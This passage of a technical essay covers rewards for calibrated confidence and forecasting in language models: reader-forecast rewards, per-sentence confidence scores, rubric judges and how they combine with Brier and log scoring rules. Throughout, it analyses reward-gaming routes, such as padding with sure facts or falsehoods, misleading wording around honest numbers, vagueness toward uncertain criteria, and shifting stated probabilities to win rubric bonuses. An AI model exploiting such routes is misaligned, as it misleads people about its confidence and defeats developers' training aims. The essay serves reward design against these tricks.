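A very noisy measure can pass the inflation tests because no change is statistically significant. Noise may partly explain why the whole-text measure passed every test, since it also missed 15 of the 37 worsened texts. The statement-by-statement measure missed only three, so noise is a less likely explanation for its result. But the manipulations were fixed in advance, and a model trained on this score might find others that inflate it. Xu and colleagues recommend testing against an adversary that searches for them.

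A score can resist manipulation without being a proper scoring rule for stated confidence. The statement-by-statement measure, for example, records only whether a text supports each statement, so "probably effective" and "certainly effective" can receive the same mark.

### Rewarding the reader's forecast

A text's wording can be scored by its effect on readers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

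Their training reward follows from this definition. The model receives a request, for example to write a paragraph about the classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship. A reader sees the paragraph and the underlying question, and assigns probabilities to possible answers without using prior knowledge. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer, *Treasure Island*.

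Because the log reward is proper, the model's expected reward is highest when its text leads the reader to the same probabilities the model assigns. If the model assigns 60% to an answer, vague text leaves the reader's probability too low and overconfident text leaves it too high. The reward can therefore discourage misleading text around an honest number, which a Brier reward can't do if it scores only the number. This works only if the text affects the reader's forecast.

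Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. They first sampled several paragraphs per request and had Claude 2 merge them into one, with each claim's confidence based on how many of the paragraphs contained it. They trained the model to imitate these merged paragraphs. In the second stage, they trained it on the reward with reinforcement learning, using two small language models as the reader. One listed the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gave each a probability.

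The simulated reader's probabilities didn't have to add up to 100%, so the model could have earned a high reward by writing a paragraph that made several answers each seem 90% likely, whichever of them was right. The researchers added a penalty for totals other than 100% and proved that a large enough penalty makes the reward strictly proper again.

The next table gives results for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The comparison model was trained with reinforcement learning to answer correctly, but not to express confidence.

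| Training | Reader | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| For correctness | Simulated | 63.3% | 0.37 |
| Imitation stage only | Simulated | 61.0% | 0.17 |
| Both stages | Simulated | 64.7% | 0.11 |
| For correctness | Human | 59.6% | 0.40 |
| Imitation stage only | Human | 57.4% | 0.16 |
| Both stages | Human | 60.1% | 0.12 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from learning to express confidence at all. The model trained for correctness stated its answers without qualification, so readers were nearly certain of them and its calibration error was close to its error rate. The proper reward then reduced the remaining calibration error by about a third. GPT-4 without special instructions was more accurate (78.0%) than the trained model but worse calibrated (0.22).

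Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. On biomedical questions, the fully trained model had a calibration error of 0.34, compared with 0.62 for the model trained for correctness. On biographies, which neither model had trained on, the researchers checked every factual claim and found calibration errors of 0.27 and 0.60, respectively. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the fully trained model gave 75% confidence that Byrne had worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and expressed uncertainty about whether he came from Ireland or Scotland. The other model stated dates and employers as facts, and several were wrong.

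The incentive depends on the simulated reader interpreting expressions of confidence as people do. If that reader treats "I am certain" as meaning 80%, a model that is 80% confident scores best by writing "I am certain", which would mislead people who take the phrase literally. Results with human readers suggest this was not a serious problem here. However, many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which leave little room for misunderstanding. Band and colleagues recommend studying how people interpret vaguer phrases.

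### A confidence for every sentence

A simpler method is to have the model state its confidence as a number after each sentence. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this as they write in *LoVeC*, using a scale from 0 to 10. A fact-checking model then compares each sentence with evidence and grades its accuracy on the same scale.

With both numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a confidence of c and a grade of f earn

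f·log(c) + (1 − f)·log(1 − c),

up to a rescaling. When the grade is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary log reward. With grades in between, the best confidence is the grade that the model expects on average. A confidence of 5 can therefore mean that a sentence is half right or that it has an even chance of being entirely right.

The reward for a response is the average over its sentences, so length alone doesn't increase it. But the model could raise the average by adding sentences it is sure about. If three sentences each have a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence in each gives an average log reward of −0.61. Adding three obvious facts at full confidence improves this to −0.31. Adding obvious falsehoods at zero confidence would work equally well, and would resemble the deliberately wrong answers that the Brier reward encourages when used alone. Zhang and colleagues also reward informative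 content, and they report that the length and accuracy of responses held steady in their experiments and that they saw no sign of such tricks.

Llama-3-8B was trained on descriptions of people, places and other subjects that users had asked chatbots about, but not on the biographies. The table gives results on fixed texts, so every method rates the same sentences. Correlation here means the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy.

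| Method | Test | Brier score | Calibration error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | User topics | 0.091 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Repeated sampling | User topics | 0.145 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Log reward with GRPO | User topics | 0.057 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Imitation only | Biographies | 0.166 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Repeated sampling | Biographies | 0.200 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Log reward with GRPO | Biographies | 0.085 | 0.04 | 0.65 |

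Repeated sampling scores a sentence by whether other responses to the same request agree with it. It ranked sentences about as well as the trained model did, so the main benefit of the reward was better calibration. The trained model also needed only one response, which made it about twenty times faster. Combining the two methods raised the correlation by around 0.05, which suggests they capture partly different information.

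Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards based on the absolute and the squared gap between confidence and grade, but the log reward worked best. The squared-gap reward is also proper, so properness alone can't explain this result. The log reward's heavier penalty for confident errors may have helped.

As with a single forecast, the wording doesn't have to match the number, so a model could write "This drug definitely works" and give it a 3. If a sentence contains several claims, its single number also doesn't show which one is doubtful.

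In the GRPO experiments, the fact-checker was a copy of the model itself with access to evidence, because using GPT-4o throughout training would have cost too much. As with the instructor's reviews, the model gets the most reward by predicting the checker's grade, even if it believes the checker is wrong.

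## Grading the reasoning as well as the probability

A forecast usually comes with an explanation, and a developer can reward the explanation using a rubric and the probability using a scoring rule. Adding the rubric is worthwhile for accuracy only if explanations that score well on it tend to come with better probabilities.

### Do good explanations go with accurate forecasts?

The largest test is the tournament study that marked human explanations on sixty reasoning patterns. Karvetski and colleagues combined the sixty marks into one score, weighting each pattern by how well it predicted accuracy, and tested the score on forecasts they had not used to set the weights. They measured each forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with that of the recent crowd on the same question, which adjusts for difficulty. Across 55,463 forecasts, the explanation score correlated with accuracy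 at .19. Among forecasters with at least ten explained forecasts in a season, average explanation score correlated with average accuracy at .51. The second correlation is much higher because averaging removes much of the luck in single outcomes.

A correlation of .19 is weak, but little else predicts the accuracy of a single forecast any better. When the researchers used one season to predict the accuracy of single forecasts in the next, the correlation was .16 for the explanation score and .13 for the forecaster's past accuracy. Past accuracy predicted a forecaster's accuracy over a whole season better, with a correlation of .70, compared with .55 for the explanation score.

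The score identifies weak forecasts much better than it identifies the best ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by explanation score. From the lowest group to the third-lowest, accuracy improved by 0.09 on the Brier scale. It improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The clearest warning signs were extreme confidence and looking only for evidence that confirms a favoured outcome. When the researchers kept only the best-explained third of thirty forecasts on each question, the crowd's combined forecast hardly improved. GRPO compares several responses to the same question, and a capable model's responses may all avoid the worst faults, in which case the score would be less useful for ranking them.

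The researchers gave GPT-4o each forecaster's probability along with the explanation, so some of the correlation may come from the probability itself. The tournament also ended in 2015, so GPT-4o's training data could have included the outcomes. To avoid the second problem, the researchers applied the same weights to forecasts on 24 questions that resolved in 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. The correlations were .16 per forecast and .46 per forecaster, nearly as high as before.

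In the original tournament, experienced forecasters rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness, using a checklist from their own training. Their ratings had a correlation of only .07 with the accuracy of a forecast, compared with .23 for GPT-4o's marks on the same explanations. The ratings had a correlation of .62 with length (the square root of the word count), although length was practically unrelated to accuracy. The raters also barely penalised extreme confidence, but they did not see the probabilities, which gave GPT-4o an advantage. On the 2025 questions, human ratings correlated with accuracy slightly better than the explanation score did per forecast (.19 against .16) but worse per forecaster (.33 against .46), and they were again closely correlated with length.

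The evidence for language models is thinner. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about past events and let them search only articles published before a chosen date. After each event, another system worked out which articles and developments had mattered. The researchers checked how many of each model's sources were among those articles (source precision) and how many of the five most important developments it had identified (key-event recall).

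| What the model did | Measure | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped causes without searching | Key-event recall | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Searched | Source precision | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Searched and mapped causes | Key-event recall | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Searched and mapped causes | Source precision | 62.6% | 48.0% |

Only the last row has a large gap, and even that could arise because some questions have both plentiful relevant news and an easy answer. Mapping the causes did not make the models more accurate. They got 64.4% of questions right when they searched and mapped causes, and 68.8% when they only searched. Human checkers also rejected 23% of the listed events they reviewed, because the events were invented, misdated or unsupported by the cited source.

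### What happens when the mark becomes the reward

These correlations come from people and models that weren't being rewarded for their rubric scores. Suppose half of all forecasts are based on real research and have an average Brier score of 0.15, while the other half just use the base rate and average 0.24. Suppose also that 90% of the researched forecasts cite dated evidence, and 20% of the others do. Forecasts with a citation then average about 0.17 and those without one 0.23, so citations predict accuracy. If a developer rewards citations, every response will soon include one. Citations will then no longer help identify the more accurate forecasts, and if nobody does more research, the overall average will stay at 0.195.

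The medical rubrics that mostly rewarded inclusion had an effect of this kind. The main evidence that the link can survive training comes from Chai and colleagues, who trained a forecasting agent on a rubric alone and found that its Brier score fell substantially. The agent also became more reliable when confident. On the 126 Polymarket questions, it made 26 forecasts with more than 90% confidence, and all of them were right. The untrained model made about as many forecasts above 90%, but only 77% of its forecasts above 80% were right.

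One possible reason is that the judge saw the agent's searches as well as its explanation, and it is harder for the agent to fake a search than to claim it did one. The size of the benefit is uncertain. With the same rubric and note-taking system, one training algorithm scored 0.151 on ForecastBench and the other, GRPO, scored 0.176 (lower is better). Responses also became 14% longer with the first algorithm and 24% longer with GRPO. Most of the extra text was reasoning, and nobody has measured how much of it was padding.

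A developer can set aside some resolved questions and check at intervals during training whether higher rubric marks still go with better Brier scores. If they don't, further gains on the rubric are probably cosmetic.

### Should the reasoning earn a reward at all?

The main argument for rewarding reasoning is that a probability alone is hard to use. A reader who knows that a 70% forecast is based on falling inflation can revise it when the next inflation figures come out, and can object if the forecaster has misread the figures. An explanation also helps readers judge a forecast when the forecaster has no track record. And a judge can grade the explanation as soon as the forecast is made, even if the question will take years to resolve or never will.

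Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a forecaster trained on outcome rewards can get a higher reward on a question by moving its answer towards 0% or 100%, whether or not it found any evidence. In maths and coding, by contrast, they consider it nearly impossible to reach a right answer without sound steps. They therefore propose also rewarding the quality of the reasoning, as judged by a language model, perhaps one trained on experts' comparisons of explanations.

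The contrast with maths is overstated, because *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) builds rubrics to catch solutions that jump to a result without a logical link. The point about extreme forecasts is only partly right. Under a proper rule, unsupported extremes lose reward on average, and many of the extreme forecasts in earlier experiments came from GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. The argument is strongest when a model trains repeatedly on a small set of questions, because it can then learn the outcomes themselves.

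One risk of rewarding reasoning is that a judge may favour whatever sounds careful. Even the tournament's human raters, who knew the subject and shared a checklist, gave higher ratings to longer explanations. Karvetski and colleagues also acknowledge that a forecaster may have made up the explanation after choosing the probability. Text that a language model writes before giving its probability can at least influence that probability, so this is the text to grade if the aim is accuracy.

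As noted earlier, agents were right about as often with flawed reasoning as without it. Chai and colleagues conclude that bad reasoning cannot be detected from outcomes. A sceptic could conclude from the same finding that the errors a rubric would penalise do not matter much for accuracy. The finding comes from only 30 questions, so a modest effect on accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.

Developers can get some of the benefits of grading the reasoning without a judge. Lee and colleagues suggest asking about related events that share causes with the main one. A model that forecasts an election could also forecast whether a candidate will lead the October polls, and a proper scoring rule can score both answers. A model that understands the race should do well on both, while a lucky guess on one is weak evidence of how it will do on the other. The developer should choose the related questions,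 since a model that chose its own could pick easy ones.

One proposal for questions that never resolve clearly, such as whether ChatGPT has had a positive effect on the teaching of English, is to use a later forecast in place of an outcome. As with an expert's estimate, penalising the squared distance between the two forecasts trains the model to report the average later forecast it expects. This equals the model's own probability if the later forecaster is honest and has all the model's information and more. If the later forecaster has a predictable bias, the model learns to copy it.

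There is a reasonable case for grading explanations because people need them, but less reason to expect the grades to improve the probabilities. A developer who wants both good explanations and honest probabilities has to combine the rubric with the scoring rule without changing which probability earns the highest expected reward.

### Adding the rubric to the Brier reward

The simplest combination is a sum. Let m be the share of rubric points the response earns, from 0 to 1, and let λ be the weight the developer gives the rubric. The reward is

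−(q − y)² + λm,

and a model with belief p expects

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + λm.

If the rubric ignores the stated probability, only the first term depends on q, so the honest report is still the single best one. This is true for any weight, even if the rubric is badly written.

The rubric's weight, λ, does affect which work raises the reward most. In the interest-rate example, reading the news raised the expected Brier reward by 0.09. With λ = 1, each point on a ten-point rubric adds 0.1, so a generic sentence about risks that gets one point adds more than reading the news. With λ = 0.1, the same sentence adds only 0.01. Even then, the model may learn to add the sentence first, because it gets the rubric point every time, while luck in each outcome obscures the benefit of research.

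A rubric that takes the number into account shifts the best report. Suppose the judge likes confident forecasts and the rubric in effect adds 0.1q to the reward. The expected reward then peaks where −2(q − p) + 0.1 = 0, which gives

q = p + 0.05.

A model that believes 70% reports 75%, and one that believes 20% reports 25%. For any smooth bonus, the shift is half the bonus's slope.

A bonus with a threshold can do much more harm. If stating at least 80% earns a bonus b, a model whose belief p is below 80% gains by stating 80% whenever b is larger than (0.8 − p)². At a belief of 70%, any bonus above 0.01 is enough.

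| Bonus for stating at least 80% | Beliefs that lead to a report of 80% |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Above 70% |
| 0.04 | Above 60% |
| 0.09 | Above 50% |
| 0.20 | Above about 35% |

The last row shows the effect of a two-point criterion for "a clear and decisive forecast" in a ten-point rubric with λ = 1, if the judge counted 80% as decisive. The model would report 80% for events it estimated to be unlikely.

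A judge may instead compare the number with its own estimate, j. If the rubric subtracts w(q − j)², the best report is a weighted average of the two views:

q = (p + wj)/(1 + w).

If the model's belief is 70%, a judge's estimate is 50% and w = 1, the model reports 60%. Lee and colleagues propose a similar pull towards the market price, to reduce the noise from single outcomes. This can be worthwhile when there are few similar questions to learn from and the price is reliable, but a model that has better information than the market will then understate how far its belief is from the price.

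A rubric can check that the explanation's wording matches the reported probability without shifting that probability, although the judge has to see both. The model can keep the honest number and change the words, provided the best available mark is the same for every probability. This may fail if a judge finds "a close call, 55%" less satisfying than "very likely, 95%". A developer can test for this by rewriting sample forecasts at several probabilities, with wording to match, and comparing the average marks. Including the consistency check in the rubric seems worthwhile, since agreement between forecast and explanation was the strongest positive sign in the tournament data.

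GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can also distort the sum of the two rewards, though usually by less. A rubric adds the same variation under both outcomes, so the amount GRPO divides by depends less on which outcome occurred. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, the sampled reports have a standard deviation of five points, and the rubric term varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reports then settle at about 74% instead of rising to 100%. Standardising the two rewards separately before adding them would restore the full distortion. Leaving out the division still removes it.

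### Multiplying the two rewards

Some developers may prefer to multiply the Brier reward by the rubric mark, so that a good forecast with a poor explanation gets little reward. With the Brier reward as it stands, this has the opposite effect. The Brier reward is never positive, so a lower mark brings the product closer to zero, its best possible value, and the model gains by failing the rubric.

The developer can fix this in two simple ways. One is to add 1 to the Brier reward before multiplying, so that it is never negative. The other is to use the rubric as a gate. A response that passes gets its ordinary Brier reward, and one that fails gets −1, the lowest possible Brier reward. The table gives the average reward for an honest report of 70%, with a pass mark of five points out of ten.

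| Rubric points | Brier × mark | (1 + Brier) × mark | Gate at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.168 | 0.632 | −0.21 |
| 2 | −0.042 | 0.158 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The log reward has no lowest value, so adding a constant can't make it safe to multiply for every possible report. If the program first limits reported probabilities to between 1% and 99%, adding 4.61 keeps the reward positive.

With the repaired product, the honest report still earns the highest expected reward as long as the mark m is above zero and doesn't depend on the reported probability or the outcome. But the product gives the rubric too much weight. For a response with eight points, reading the news raises the average reward from 0.608 to 0.680, while gaining a ninth point without reading the news raises it to 0.684. Multiplying by 0.9 + 0.1m instead of m fixes this, because the ninth point then adds less than a tenth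 as much reward as reading the news.

A judge who knows the outcome causes a further problem. Suppose the judge gives an explanation that favours a rate cut 0.9 if the bank cuts and 0.6 if it does not, because the reasoning looks better in hindsight. Under the repaired product, a model that believes 70% does best by reporting

(0.7 × 0.9)/(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 78%.

When the same marks are added to the proper score, the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its honest probability, because changing that probability doesn't change the marks. Measures such as key-event recall depend on which events turned out to be important, so if a reward includes them at all, it should add them to the proper score.

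The gate suits faults that a model can avoid whatever it believes. Chai and colleagues use one in their rubric. A stage of research earns −1 if it contains a serious violation, such as an invented fact, and otherwise earns its rubric score, which is never negative. Ordinary weaknesses only lower the rubric score. If a gate also failed forecasts for being "too extreme", it would push a model that believes 98% to report a probability closer to 50%.

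### Keeping the judge away from the number

The surest way to keep the probability from affecting the rubric score is to remove it, along with any provisional estimates in the reasoning, before the judge reads the text. The tournament's human raters worked this way. Wording such as "almost certain" still hints at the probability, and a judge who likes decisive prose can still train the model to sound more certain than it is.

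To deal with that, a second reader can estimate the probability from the explanation alone, and the program can score this estimate against the outcome with a separate Brier reward. The total reward is highest on average when both the stated number and the reader's estimate equal the model's belief. This extends the earlier method of scoring a reader's forecast, and it removes the reward for stating an honest 70% but explaining it in language that suggests 95%.

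The developer can also control which words each reward affects, as Ma and colleagues did for answers and confidence. For forecasts, the rubric reward could apply only to the reasoning, so that a judge's bias toward high probabilities would not directly affect the stated probability. The bias could still encourage reasoning that leads to high probabilities, but the scoring rule would then train the model to report its probability honestly after that reasoning.

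It is less clear whether the scoring rule should also update the reasoning. Outcome rewards have sometimes damaged the reasoning text, but they also improved how the agent trained by Ye and colleagues did research. Applying the scoring rule only to the probability would prevent both effects. A reasonable starting point is to apply the Brier reward to the whole response and the rubric to the reasoning alone, and to restrict the Brier reward to the probability if the reasoning starts to deteriorate.

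### Giving uncertain judgements less weight

Judges are surer of some criteria than of others. They can easily decide whether an explanation gives a base rate, but not whether it treats the other side fairly. An ordinary rubric still counts both marks in full. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) weight each mark by how certain the judge seems to be.

The method gives the judge each criterion in six different wordings and takes the majority answer. It measures the judge's consistency by the gap between the average answer and the majority answer, which is zero if all six agree and one third if they split four to two. The program compares this gap with the errors the same judge made on about 2,000 criteria with known answers. The weight is roughly the share of those errors that were at least as large as the gap, so a split vote usually gets a low weight.

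With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, weighting raised agreement with human preferences between pairs of responses from 63.3% to 69.8% on one set of research questions, and from 78.0% to 80.2% on a general set. The researchers also trained two small models with GRPO on chat and science prompts. Qwen3-8B scored 65.7% on GPQA-Diamond, an advanced science test, when trained with the weights and 55.1% without them. GLM-4-9B scored 50.0% with the weights and 33.3% without them. These are large gains for a change in weighting, but they come from one training set and 150 training steps, and none of the tests involved forecasts.

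The method detects when a judge's marks vary with the wording, so it can miss errors the judge makes consistently. If the judge wrongly accepts "central banks often cut when inflation falls" as a base rate under all six wordings, that mark gets a high weight. Pan and colleagues also warn that their guarantee assumes the responses resemble those used to set the weights, and that this resemblance weakens as training changes the model. They suggest repeating the calibration during training.

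The method rescales the weights for each response so that they add up to 1, so an uncertain criterion makes the others count for more. This may create a new incentive to be vague about the criteria a response fails. Suppose a response clearly meets two of three equally weighted criteria and clearly fails the third. It scores 2/3, or 0.67. If vaguer wording leaves the judge unsure about the third criterion, and its weight drops to a fifth of the others', the score rises to 2/2.2, or 0.91, although the response still fails that criterion. Dividing by a fixed total instead would keep the score at 0.67.

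### A comparison nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model on the same questions with a rubric in one run and a proper scoring rule in another. Chai and colleagues trained on a rubric but had no Brier-reward run for comparison. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared proper rules with one another on 965 test questions. Every trained version had a better Brier score and lower calibration error than the untrained model. Training on the Brier reward gave the best Brier score, and training on the log reward gave the lowest calibration error. Comparing these results with the rubric results would mean little, because the starting models, questions and sources of information all differ.

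A fair test would train copies of one model on the same questions, each with a different reward: the rubric, the Brier reward, their sum, or a reward for correct format only. It would need a fairly large set of test questions. If two trained models typically differ by ten percentage points on events with about a 70% chance, the difference between their Brier scores varies by about 0.09 from one question to the next. Detecting an average difference of 0.01 then takes around 340 independent questions, more than the 229 and 126 on which Chai and colleagues compared Brier scores. Readers who don't know which reward produced which explanation would also have to judge whether the explanations helped them, since the Brier score doesn't measure that.
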